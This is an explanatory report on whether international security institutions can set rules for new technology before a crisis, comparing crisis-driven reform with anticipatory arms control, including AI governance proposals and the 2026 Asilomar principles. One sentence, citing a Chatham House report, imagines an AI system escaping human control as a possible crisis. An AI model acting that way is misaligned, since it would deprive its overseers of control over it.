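# Can international security institutions adapt before a technology-driven crisis?

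## What a security regime is and why timing matters

An international security regime is the set of rules, norms and procedures by which states restrain themselves in one area of security, expecting other states to do the same. The best-known example is the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, which centers on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supports the treaty with inspections, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of supplier countries, supports it with export guidelines that have no legal force of their own.

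New technology puts security regimes under pressure because rules written for one generation of weapons may fit the next one badly or not cover it at all. Governments then have to decide whether to write new rules now, while they are partly guessing at the danger, or later, when the danger is clear and may already have killed people. Scholars call the resulting change in an international regime "regime change"; they do not mean the overthrow of a government.

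### Why security has few regimes

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gave the definition that most later work starts from. A regime exists where states dealing with one another in some field have come to expect the same things, based on shared principles, norms, rules and procedures for making joint decisions. In the nuclear regime, the belief that nuclear war becomes more likely as more states get nuclear weapons is a principle. The expectation that states without the bomb will not acquire it is a norm, a shared standard of how states ought to behave. The duty to accept inspectors is a rule, and the conference where members periodically review the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a procedure.

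Krasner distinguished regimes from one-off bargains. Members of a regime sometimes give up a short-term advantage because they expect others to return the favour later. He cited an example from Robert Jervis, who wrote on security in the same volume. Both sides in the Korean War observed limits, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, but Jervis did not count this as a regime because they did so only while the limits suited them.

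By this standard there are few security regimes, because misplaced trust is dangerous. No authority stands above states to enforce a deal, so, as Jervis had argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, policies that benefit everyone when all cooperate may bring disaster when some do not. A government that loses some trade when its partner cheats on a tariff deal can retaliate, but it may discover cheating on a missile limit too late to respond. Security is also more competitive than trade, and states have trouble telling how much of it they have or need. Jervis found one clear case of a working security regime, the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe, in which the great powers held back because they expected the others to do the same. He did not consider the US-Soviet relations of his own day a regime, despite years of arms agreements, because he thought the two governments' restraint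 simply followed their power and interests.

Jervis's test for a security regime is demanding, and later writers on arms control mostly do not apply it. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, speaks of nuclear, chemical and biological regimes wherever lasting rules exist. This looser usage is more practical, but Jervis is still right that a signature shows only that restraint suited a government when it signed. The real evidence is whether the government keeps to the rules when restraint no longer suits it.

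### New rules, new readings, collapse

Governments can meet a new danger by adding rules. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, when the NPT was already in force, and *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025) recounts how the shock led supplier states to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Krasner would call this change within a regime, because the export rules changed but the norm against nuclear spread did not. He reserved the phrase "change of the regime" for changes to the norm itself, such as banning a weapon that armies had previously treated as ordinary.

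Governments can also leave a text unchanged and agree on how it applies to a new case. Kühn (2019), in *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?*, notes that states committed to arms control have usually sent disputes over new weapons to technical working groups, which adjusted or modernised the rules. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how much has changed. In Krasner's trade example, rich countries described special terms for poor ones as a temporary exception to the old regime, while speakers for the Third World called them the start of a new one. He concluded that behaviour alone could not show which description was right.

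A violation alone does not show that a regime has collapsed. Krasner contrasted spies working under diplomatic cover, who hide what they do and so leave the norm unchallenged, with Iran, which challenged it openly by backing the seizure of American diplomats. Similarly, the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale but in secret, and Trager observes that only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to possess biological weapons. When treaties do collapse, Kühn mainly blames lost political interest in restraint and warns against making technology the scapegoat.

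### From proposal to treaty in force

A binding treaty, which creates obligations under international law for the states that join it, takes a long time to make. Bennett interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and examined ten arms control treaties in detail. He found that much of the work comes before formal negotiation begins. Officials and scientists draft definitions and work out verification, which is how parties or an inspectorate check that others comply. Some states had been working on verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) for about thirty years before the treaty was agreed. The drafts then go no further until the major powers are on speaking terms and a government is willing to put effort into sponsoring them. An approaching election alone can stop a sponsor from acting.

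Delegates then negotiate, mostly in small groups, over technical language that they must reconcile with instructions from home. The forum matters a good deal because any one state can block a decision under a consensus rule. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has such a rule, and it has been deadlocked for so long that governments increasingly bypass it and work through the UN General Assembly.

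If the talks succeed, the text passes through four more steps:

- Adoption is the formal act by which the negotiating parties, in the definition of DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, "establish the form and content of a treaty". It obliges nobody to join.
- Signature usually signals willingness to go on. Where a treaty requires ratification, IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains, signing does not yet express consent to be bound, though the signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.
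- Ratification is the act by which a signatory gives that consent. Many governments need their legislature's approval first, so domestic politics can hold a treaty up for years.
- Entry into force is the moment when the treaty becomes legally binding on those that have consented. The text itself sets the condition, often a minimum number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments opened for signature in 1996, has never met its condition.

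These delays complicate any claim about timing. Governments may adopt a treaty soon after a shock but base it on rules drafted years earlier, so the adoption date is weak evidence of when the rules were developed.

### How a norm spreads

A treaty can also be in force but have little influence because few governments think the conduct it bans is wrong. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) described three stages by which such a norm takes hold. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade governments that something long accepted is unacceptable. Their example from the laws of war is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who campaigned for the protection of the wounded after his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. In the second, the cascade, states adopt the norm largely by imitation, because they feel pressure to conform and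 want legitimacy and esteem. In the last, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm, just as few now debate whether armies may attack medical staff.

Between emergence and cascade lies a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink say rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Votes for women took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to reach twenty states; some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Anti-personnel landmines went much faster. Sixty states backed a ban by May 1997, and in December 124 joined the Ottawa treaty. (Finnemore and Sikkink say these states "ratified" it, but the treaty had only just opened for signature that month.)

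Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis. They admit that nobody has explained why tipping happens, and they stress that many norms never reach a tipping point. They add that some states count for more than others because the norm cannot achieve its aim without them. France and Britain, both landmine producers, were such states in 1997. The United States stayed out of the landmine ban, and the cascade went ahead anyway. If only three or four countries can build a weapon, a third of the world's governments could agree to ban it without much reducing the danger.

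### Soft and hard agreements

States can put the same restraint into very different legal forms. An informal agreement is a political commitment without legal force: a gentlemen's agreement, a declaration, a set of shared guidelines, or a matched moratorium, in which each side suspends an activity for as long as the other does. It is tempting to treat informal and binding as two boxes. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three sliding scales instead. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment binds in law. Precision is how clearly it says what states must and must not do. Delegation is how much authority states hand to third parties, such as courts or inspectorates, to interpret and apply it. Some of their examples, with each scale reduced to high or low:

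| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US-Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Vienna ozone convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975), on European security | Low | High | Low |
| Spheres of influence | Low | Low | Low |

The coding is rough, and Abbott and colleagues call the Helsinki text only "moderately precise", but the table shows that binding agreements can differ in how exact they are and how much authority they give to others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water binds its members in quite exact terms but gives almost no authority to anyone else. A regime can also harden with time. The Vienna convention bound its members to very little until governments added the far more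 exact Montreal Protocol two years later.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could ask whether harder law increases it. An informal agreement can take effect sooner because it needs no ratification, but it may not hold as well.

### The timing problem

The Collingridge dilemma, or the timing problem, is the difficulty of acting at the right moment to control a technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know what the harms are and be able to change the technology, but they can seldom do both at the same time. Early on, nobody knows enough to say which controls are worth having. By the time people do know, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, "constituencies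 that have accreted around the technology" have an interest in keeping it and obstruct control.

Trager gives the example of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. Their software is easy to copy and spread. Destroying existing weapons and suppressing know-how may be much harder than keeping both from spreading. But before they spread, the worst dangers he describes, such as untraceable mass attacks, are still projections.

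In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) sums up the dilemma by saying that early action is easy but uncertain. It is doubtful that early action is easy in security. Trager expects some powerful states to refuse to give up autonomous weapons because they think the weapons will prove useful, and a state can think so before it has built any. Negotiators who start early avoid having to deal with entrenched users, but they still face the rivalry that Jervis described.

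### What counts as the crisis

States adopt an anticipatory agreement before a technology has caused the large harm they mean to prevent. They adopt a reactive agreement in response to such harm or a near miss. Sorting real cases into these two groups is difficult because governments respond to at least three different things.

A security regime can follow a disaster, a near miss, or harm that builds up slowly with no single event to mark it. Bennett links the Chemical Weapons Convention to a disaster, the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war. Kühn's example of a near miss is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, after which Washington and Moscow agreed on several rules. Landmines caused slow harm, killing and maiming civilians for years after the wars in which they were laid.

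The landmine ban was reactive but followed no crisis, if a crisis is a sudden event, either serious harm or a near miss, that governments treat as demanding an urgent response. Chesterman uses the word more broadly, calling climate change a "slow-moving crisis", and by his usage the landmine case would probably count too. Nuclear weapons are even harder to classify. Kühn estimates that the international community took almost a quarter of a century to agree on global rules against their spread. Those rules came after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, but before any war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. They are reactive if the harm in question is the destruction of cities by nuclear weapons, but anticipatory if it is a nuclear exchange.

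Bennett judges arms control treaties to be "overwhelmingly reactive", but he counts a treaty as reactive if it followed either a disaster or an imminent threat. If only actual disasters counted, fewer of his cases would be reactive. He also chose his ten treaties partly for their wide ratification and good compliance, so they cannot show how often a shock produced no treaty.

Two disputes recur in the literature on this subject. The first is whether governments accept serious limits only after a shock has made them politically possible, or can agree on them while the harm is still only predicted. The second is whether states facing a fast-moving technology do better with an informal agreement that can start soon or a binding treaty that may take a decade or more.

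## The view that major reform needs a crisis

Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He writes that the League of Nations would not have existed without the First World War, nor the United Nations without the Second. He traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the modern taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of Ypres and Passchendaele. He grants that swift action is sometimes possible, citing the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

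His cases support him unevenly. The United Nations fits well, since governments signed its Charter in June 1945, while the war with Japan continued. The IAEA fits less well, because it began work only in 1957, twelve years after the atomic bombings. Hiroshima explains why people wanted such an agency, but not why they got one in 1957 rather than in 1946, when the first talks on international control of atomic energy were under way. A shock can shape what governments fear for decades, which is different from giving them a few months in which a deal is possible. Most research on crises and reform concerns the second effect.

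Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case for this view in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a London policy institute. They argue that there are no binding international rules on AI because the main players do not want them, not because nobody foresaw the need. The United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI system. Better-designed summits will not change either position. A crisis might, for example if financial markets freeze, an autonomous weapon crosses a red line or an AI system escapes human control. They say rapid progress "may only" become feasible when the consequences of inaction become too serious, which is more cautious than Chesterman's "requires".

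### How a shock opens a window

Most policy stays the same in ordinary times. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes one explanation, the "policy monopoly", which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced in 1993. Under such a monopoly, stable conditions control both how people define an issue and which institutions handle it, so policy can stagnate for long periods until the monopoly breaks down.

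A crisis first makes inaction harder to defend. Before a disaster, a government that accepts limits gives something up to avoid a harm that may never come. Once a disaster has harmed people, a leader who does nothing has to explain why. This weakens the ministries, companies and foreign governments that could normally block a decision, because they now have to object in public and face the consequences.

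In a crisis, a small number of heads of government, regulators or technical experts take decisions that would normally pass through many offices. Wilkinson and colleagues add that this works only if others accept the decision-makers' authority as legitimate, because the response stalls if they contest it. The decision-makers also need a way to carry out their decisions, such as an existing legal mandate, an international forum or an emergency procedure. Crises rarely create such channels, but they do lead people to use existing ones faster.

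The opportunity does not last. Attention moves on, the old interests recover, or another crisis arrives.

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, called this opportunity a policy window, now its usual name, in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his model as three streams of activity that run side by side: problems competing for attention, policies proposed as solutions, and politics, such as the national mood and which party holds power. A window opens when the streams come together and advocates can push their proposal onto the agenda. A disaster, which Kingdon called a focusing event, can provide the push, but in this model someone must already have a solution.

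Thomas Birkland made the idea testable by defining a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, concentrates that harm on a place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He included the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998), a study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, found that most such events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Interest groups then often fought to expand or contain the issue.

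A problem can reach the agenda without leading to reform. DeLeo and colleagues note that the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings capture attention but seldom change the law. They report research suggesting that one-off events tend not to open windows for reform, which open instead as experience of a problem accumulates. Even when a new law passes, it may only increase funding for existing programmes.

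Most of this evidence comes from politics inside one country, usually the United States, where a majority in the legislature can outvote a reform's opponents. Arms control treaties bind only the states that agree to join them, so a shock can produce one only if it moves several rival governments in the same direction at about the same time.

### What students of regimes found

Oran Young, an American political scientist who works mainly on environmental agreements, brought shocks into the study of international regimes. Young (1982) named three pressures that change an established regime: internal contradictions, shifts in the underlying distribution of power, and outside forces. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asked why states manage to set up regimes for some cross-border problems but not for other, seemingly similar ones. One of his hypotheses was that outside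 shocks help, because negotiators tend to get stuck haggling over who gains what, and a shock can make them settle.

In *Polar politics*, Young and Osherenko (1993) tested ideas about regime formation in case studies that included fur seals, polar bears, the ozone layer and Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995) combined the results of this and related research in *The Study of International Regimes*. They concluded that regimes form along several tracks and that a search for necessary conditions is likely to prove "frustrating and relatively fruitless". They found that the most consistent factor was leadership, which one or more individuals had provided at a turning point in virtually every successful case.

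Chesterman claims that a crisis is necessary, so this finding counts against that claim, at least for regimes of ordinary size. He could reply that he means only the great institutions of world order, which are too few for a proper test. That would make his claim harder to refute but less useful, because a rule on autonomous weapons or AI testing need not be on the scale of the United Nations.

Outside events can also hinder negotiations. The First World War stopped the talks over Svalbard for six years, and the regime that states created in 1920 was radically different from the proposals of 1914. In the 1970s, an easing of Cold War tensions, rather than a crisis, helped states reach agreement. The Soviet Union wanted to show a cooperative spirit in the European security talks, which gave states the impetus to agree a convention on air pollution in 1979. Levy and colleagues treat both the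 war and the thaw as background events, unconnected with the substance of the negotiations and hard to predict. Shocks can therefore help a regime to form, as Young proposed, but they can also hinder it, and other kinds of events can help too.

### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

The best modern example of fast reform after a disaster comes from civil nuclear power. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow made no public announcement until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, on 26 September, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions in Vienna. The first requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident whose fallout may cross borders and endanger them. The second sets out how states ask for help and give it. The notification convention entered into force a month after adoption,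 which is exceptionally quick for a binding treaty.

Wilkinson and colleagues say that the disaster pushed governments to adopt binding conventions "that Cold War tensions had previously blocked". They also credit the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate, and the nature of the threat, which was impossible to ignore and could cross any border.

The drafters of the two conventions started from existing IAEA guidelines. The agency had issued one set in 1984, on mutual assistance in a nuclear emergency, and another in 1985, on which accidents governments should report and what information they should exchange when radioactive material crosses a border. Each convention covers the subject of one set. Government experts settled both drafts in about four weeks in the summer of 1986, and they probably could not have done so if they had first had to work out what counts as a reportable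 accident.

The guidelines, however, were non-binding suggestions for arrangements that governments might make with one another. The conventions turned much of that advice into legal duties, which governments had not been willing to accept before April 1986. In this case, the preparation accounts for much of the content and speed of the agreements, but governments agreed to be bound because of the disaster.

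The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, may have helped prompt this preparation, since the guidelines appeared five and six years later. If so, the case fits the research on accumulated experience better than the idea that a single crisis changes everything.

The conventions were also limited in scope. States must report reactor accidents, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Neither convention set rules for building or running reactors safely. Soon after the explosion, states agreed to warn and help one another, which required little of them, but they did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of their own power stations until 1994, eight years after the explosion.

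### From the Cuban Missile Crisis to the test ban

The second case, Kühn's example of a near miss, is closer to arms control. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries were close to war. Two agreements followed within ten months. On 20 June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear tests except those underground.

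The Cuban missile crisis explains the hotline well. During the crisis, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his final acceptance read out on Moscow radio to save time. Both men saw the same fault at the same time, and the hotline was a cheap remedy that didn't require either of them to give up any weapons.

The test ban is a weaker example. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had opened talks on ending nuclear tests in October 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, but couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on underground explosions. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a draft that left out underground tests, which the Soviet Union rejected. The following July, negotiators in Moscow agreed on a treaty of the same scope in less than two weeks. The central compromise had therefore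 been drafted about seven weeks before the missiles were discovered, and the main change by the next summer was that the Soviet Union accepted it.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably helped bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but there were other causes. Public alarm over radioactive fallout had been growing since the 1950s, and the Soviet quarrel with China gave Moscow a reason to want better relations with Washington. One case is not enough to separate the effects of these causes. As with Chernobyl, the shock was followed by agreement on the part of the problem that was easiest to settle. The treaty still allowed underground testing, which both sides continued for decades.

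### Prepared texts

These two cases fit the more careful version of the crisis view that Wilkinson and colleagues defend. They argue that crises often produce rules, but whether those rules are fair or lasting depends on earlier preparation. They therefore want governments to write "off-the-shelf" agreements now. These are called prepared texts in this report, meaning draft rules or guidelines that exist before a crisis and can be adopted after it.

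They set three requirements for such a text. States should settle its core at the drafting stage, including the main obligations, the technical language and at least an outline of how to handle compliance. The text should be modular, so that governments can pick the parts that fit the crisis that occurs. It should also rely on existing enforcement bodies, alone or alongside new ones. Governments can leave the most contentious questions, such as who bears the costs and how far the rules may limit sovereignty, for the approval and entry-into-force stage.

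Their main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in cooling. The United States had led the drafting of an amendment, and the text was ready years before enough governments agreed to adopt it. The example shows that a finished draft can save time, but Wilkinson and colleagues say the wait was for "political alignment" and name no disaster that ended it. This suggests that a crisis is only one of the things that may lead governments to adopt a draft.

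Leaving the hardest questions until later also has a drawback. In arms control, everything else often depends on who may inspect what. Governments could have adopted the draft of August 1962 because it avoided that question by allowing the tests that were hardest to verify. If a text only postpones the question, governments may find when they need the text that it lacks the one part they cannot improvise.

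The other preparations Wilkinson and colleagues recommend do not depend on treaties. They want back-channels between governments, modelled on the hotline. Because AI companies hold most of the data on how their systems behave and fail, they also want better ways for the companies to share information with officials. They would give the government institutes that test AI models a formal role in emergencies and have developers build in a way to shut systems down. An international body can adopt some procedures within its own mandate without waiting for its members to negotiate a treaty.

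### Four conditions and three crises

Wilkinson and colleagues compared three crises unrelated to weapons treaties to find out when a crisis leads to lasting rules. They conclude that the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 succeeded because four conditions held at once: the harm struck all the major powers in much the same way, capable institutions already existed, people broadly agreed on what had happened and why, and a few bodies had the authority to act fast.

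In the 2008 financial crisis, more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared, and banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers and used them. The G20 group of large economies became the main forum for coordination, and governments turned an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum, into the stronger Financial Stability Board. Regulators then agreed on the Basel III rules, which set how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules. Wilkinson and colleagues take this as a warning to any state that arrives at the next crisis without a plan.

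In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in one day, locking their files and demanding payment. It disrupted over a third of the trusts that run hospitals in England and cost the health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, building on the recently founded National Cyber Security Centre. Little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

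Wilkinson and colleagues nevertheless credit WannaCry with helping to clarify what states may not do in cyberspace, such as attack hospitals. Here too, though, the text came first. A group of government experts at the UN had developed these norms as early as 2015, two years before the attack. WannaCry may have made governments take them more seriously.

People who hold this view treat COVID-19 as a warning that even a large and urgent crisis may not bring governments together. Official counts put the deaths at more than 7 million, and estimates of total excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Governments argued over where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and blamed one another, while the World Health Organization had no power to enforce anything. States later adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but its commitments on matters such as fair access to vaccines and long-term funding are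 vague or non-binding.

DeLeo and colleagues interpret the same failure differently, arguing that COVID-19 was not a focusing event by Birkland's definition because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and experts had expected something like it. If they are right, the pandemic is not evidence against the theory of windows. But the theory then explains little about dangers that build up over months, as some dangers from new technology may.

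The four conditions are plausible, but three cases are not enough to establish them. Wilkinson and colleagues chose crises with different kinds of response and then looked for what distinguished the successful one, so the conditions describe those cases but have not yet predicted a new one. The condition "pre-existing institutions" is particularly vague. The World Health Organization was more than seventy years old in 2020 and used its existing emergency procedures. Excluding it as too weak risks judging an institution's strength by whether the response succeeded. Age may not help either. Young has argued that environmental and resource regimes tend to become entrenched and rigid over time, which makes them more vulnerable to stress.

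The condition of symmetric harm is the hardest to meet in security, because most military crises, unlike banking collapses, have an enemy behind them. The side that gained from an attack has little reason to help ban the weapon that made it possible. The Cuban Missile Crisis was unusual in that it left both governments afraid of the same outcome. Chernobyl was an accident, and its fallout reached both East and West. Wilkinson and colleagues list the misuse of autonomous weapons among the shocks that might create an opportunity for AI rules, but by their own account a crisis with disputed origins and somebody to blame is among the least likely to produce them. An accident that alarmed every major power at once would be more likely to lead to such rules than an attack.

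### The objection that this means waiting for harm

If serious rules come only after a disaster, governments may conclude that there is no point in trying before one. Wilkinson and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say that crises are not desirable and call their approach "explicitly second-best" because it would be better for states and companies to agree on a common solution in advance. They consider that out of reach for now, so they want governments to use the time to prepare. They argue that without preparation, the rules adopted after a crisis will probably be bad.

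Even if major reform needs a crisis, people have to draft texts, train officials and set up back-channels before the harm occurs, so the view is not an argument for passivity. Little is lost if a draft is never needed.

Preparing a text in advance does not fully answer a second worry, that the first crisis may do too much damage for the world to learn from it. The world could absorb Chernobyl, terrible as it was. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in war, there would have been no treaty signing the next summer. Where a technology's first large failure might be beyond repair, a prepared text is useful only if a smaller accident or a near miss comes first, which nobody can arrange.

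Preparation may also weaken the effort to agree now, if officials who do not want limits can point to an unused draft as proof that they are acting. The record of 1984 and 1985 suggests a partial remedy. The IAEA published its guidelines as advice that governments could start to follow at once, and the guidelines later gave governments a starting point when they wanted a binding agreement. Preparation of that kind gives some protection even if the crisis never comes.

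## The view that rules can be agreed before harm

Some specialists think governments need not wait for a disaster, even a small one, before agreeing on rules. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) apply this view to AI that could affect nuclear and biological weapons. They define anticipatory arms control as seeking restraint before a technology takes a military form or becomes hard to restrict for some other reason. They argue that there is much less room for restraint once a company has released a model, nuclear planners have adopted it or laboratories have built it into biological work.

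An unstated part of this argument is that a ban faces less opposition before any army owns the weapon. At that stage, no units are trained to use it, no factory depends on orders for it and no war plan relies on it. Any of these would give somebody a reason to fight a ban.

Shaw and colleagues also doubt that existing institutions could react quickly to a shock. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. That year's conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, and negotiators had removed every mention of AI from the draft.

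### Asilomar in 2026 and 1975

In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a California research institute with which all three are affiliated, brought more than 100 experts to the Asilomar conference grounds. The programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists speakers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind alongside former US officials, weapons scientists and a Swiss diplomat. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) explain this mix of speakers in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but they need weapons experts to judge whether it is a real danger. The organisers want a standing forum where the two groups can decide together which capabilities need scrutiny or limits.

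In June Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, published seven principles. In summary:

1. AI must strengthen the barriers to using nuclear and biological weapons, and never weaken them.
2. Humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons and be able to override what an AI system recommends.
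3. States should adapt their existing practices of restraint to AI, for example through commitments that make escalation by mistake less likely.
4. AI developers should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.
5. Inspectors who use AI must keep to established standards of evidence, and humans must remain accountable for the conclusions.
6. Governance should include the whole world, and limits on access to dangerous capabilities should come with efforts to reduce the incentives for seeking them.
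7. Safeguards should prevent AI-made disinformation about these weapons and AI-aided attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The conference secretariat adopted these principles after the meeting, without a vote by the participants. They contain no thresholds and no means of checking compliance, and Berke and colleagues present them as an agenda for further work. The second principle, which is the most exact, would allow new warning and command systems for nuclear forces only if somebody has shown that they reduce the risk of nuclear use. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and a number of states, none of which they name, have endorsed continuing the process. They also concede that a process run by Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. The process is not yet broad enough to avoid this problem, since the conference programme lists no speaker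 from a Chinese or Russian institution.

The organisers chose the site for its history. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and some feared they might accidentally create new pathogens. In July 1974 a group of American scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. Many colleagues protested, but everybody observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar in February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, to decide whether and how the work could resume.

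Participants at the Asilomar conference decided, though not unanimously, that most research on recombinant DNA could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment, ranging from the ordinary practice of a clinical laboratory to work behind air locks with a shower on the way out. Experimenters would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and put off a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The precautions were to be strictest at the beginning and to change as people learned more.

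That last feature eases the timing problem, because the scientists could act on a guess and revise it later. They turned out to have overestimated the danger. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that researchers had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments with no documented harm to public health. The US National Institutes of Health had meanwhile turned the recommendations into guidelines. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that every institution the agency funds must follow them, and that the agency relaxed them in some areas and tightened them in others as evidence accumulated.

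The 1975 meeting is a seriously incomplete model for arms control, though, because it dealt with laboratory accidents and left out biological warfare, which states had already addressed in the Biological Weapons Convention. The scientists were restraining themselves, and a public funder could enforce the result, so nobody had to trust a hostile government. Berg doubted that the model would work again. He thought it had succeeded partly because the scientists settled the matter before an entrenched opposition could form, and he warned that newer disputes often involved economic self-interest. The AI industry has that self-interest, and Herzog and colleagues say that it has often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable models. The 1975 meeting is good evidence that researchers can agree on precautions early, but evidence that rival governments can do the same has to come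 from treaties.

### Antarctica, 1959

The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in Washington on 1 December 1959, bans military measures and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets members inspect any station at any time. No government had exploded a nuclear device there or planned to, so the treaty is about as purely anticipatory as an arms control agreement can be.

The nuclear clause was the last point the delegates settled. In *Cold Calculations*, the historian Ryan Musto shows that the United States resisted it most. American officials agreed from the start to forgo weapons tests in Antarctica, but they wanted to keep the right to "peaceful nuclear explosions", which some scientists hoped to use for research, mining and digging harbours. When Argentina proposed in October to ban all nuclear explosions, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France objected, and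 Argentina withdrew the proposal the next day.

Governments knew about radioactive fallout from tests elsewhere, but they could only guess what an explosion would do in Antarctica. In 1956 India had worried that one might dislodge the ice cap and stop the monsoon, though American officials said no known scientific evidence supported this. Australians pointed out that winds from the south would carry fallout over their cities. The Argentine public was still alarmed by American nuclear tests above the South Atlantic in 1958. In November 1959 the Argentine congress called for a complete ban, and Argentina's delegates then refused to sign a treaty that did not deal with the matter.

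The American delegation gave way on explosions in Antarctica on 24 November, "solely for the sake of obtaining a treaty", as its leader put it. The State Department had already noticed that the US Atomic Energy Commission had never shown a special interest in explosions there, so the United States was giving up little for a treaty worth a good deal. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records the argument in Washington the year before the conference. The Joint Chiefs opposed international control of the continent, and Admiral Arleigh Burke complained that the Soviets did not keep their agreements. Paul Daniels, the department's adviser on Antarctica, replied that the United States would have a better chance of watching the Soviet bases under an international arrangement than without one. A treaty would also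 freeze territorial disputes between American allies and win the United States some credit abroad.

So self-interest explains much of the agreement, and Moore (2008), in *Particular generalisation*, suggests that US policy was less enlightened than many accounts claim. But a white paper from Kobe University calls the inspections a significant breakthrough, because the Soviet Union kept resisting on-site inspection in other negotiations. Inspections were presumably easier to accept in a place where neither side had much to hide.

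### Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963–1967

Governments reached the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit in stages, starting with non-binding statements. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. A year later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union was ready to agree to keep them out of orbit, and the United States responded that it was ready too. On 17 October 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 1884, which welcomed both statements and called on all states not to place such weapons in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made this a legal duty.

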